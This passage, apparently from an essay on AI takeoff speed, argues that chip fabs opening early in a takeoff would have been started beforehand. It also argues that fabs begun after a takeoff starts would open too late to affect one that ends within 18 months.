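Finally, the growth rates are those of an industry that has expanded steadily for many years. The fabs opening in the first two or three years of a takeoff would be ones that companies had already started, based on the demand they expected at the time. If the takeoff ended within 18 months, fabs started after it began would open too late to affect it, whether their lead time was two years or five.
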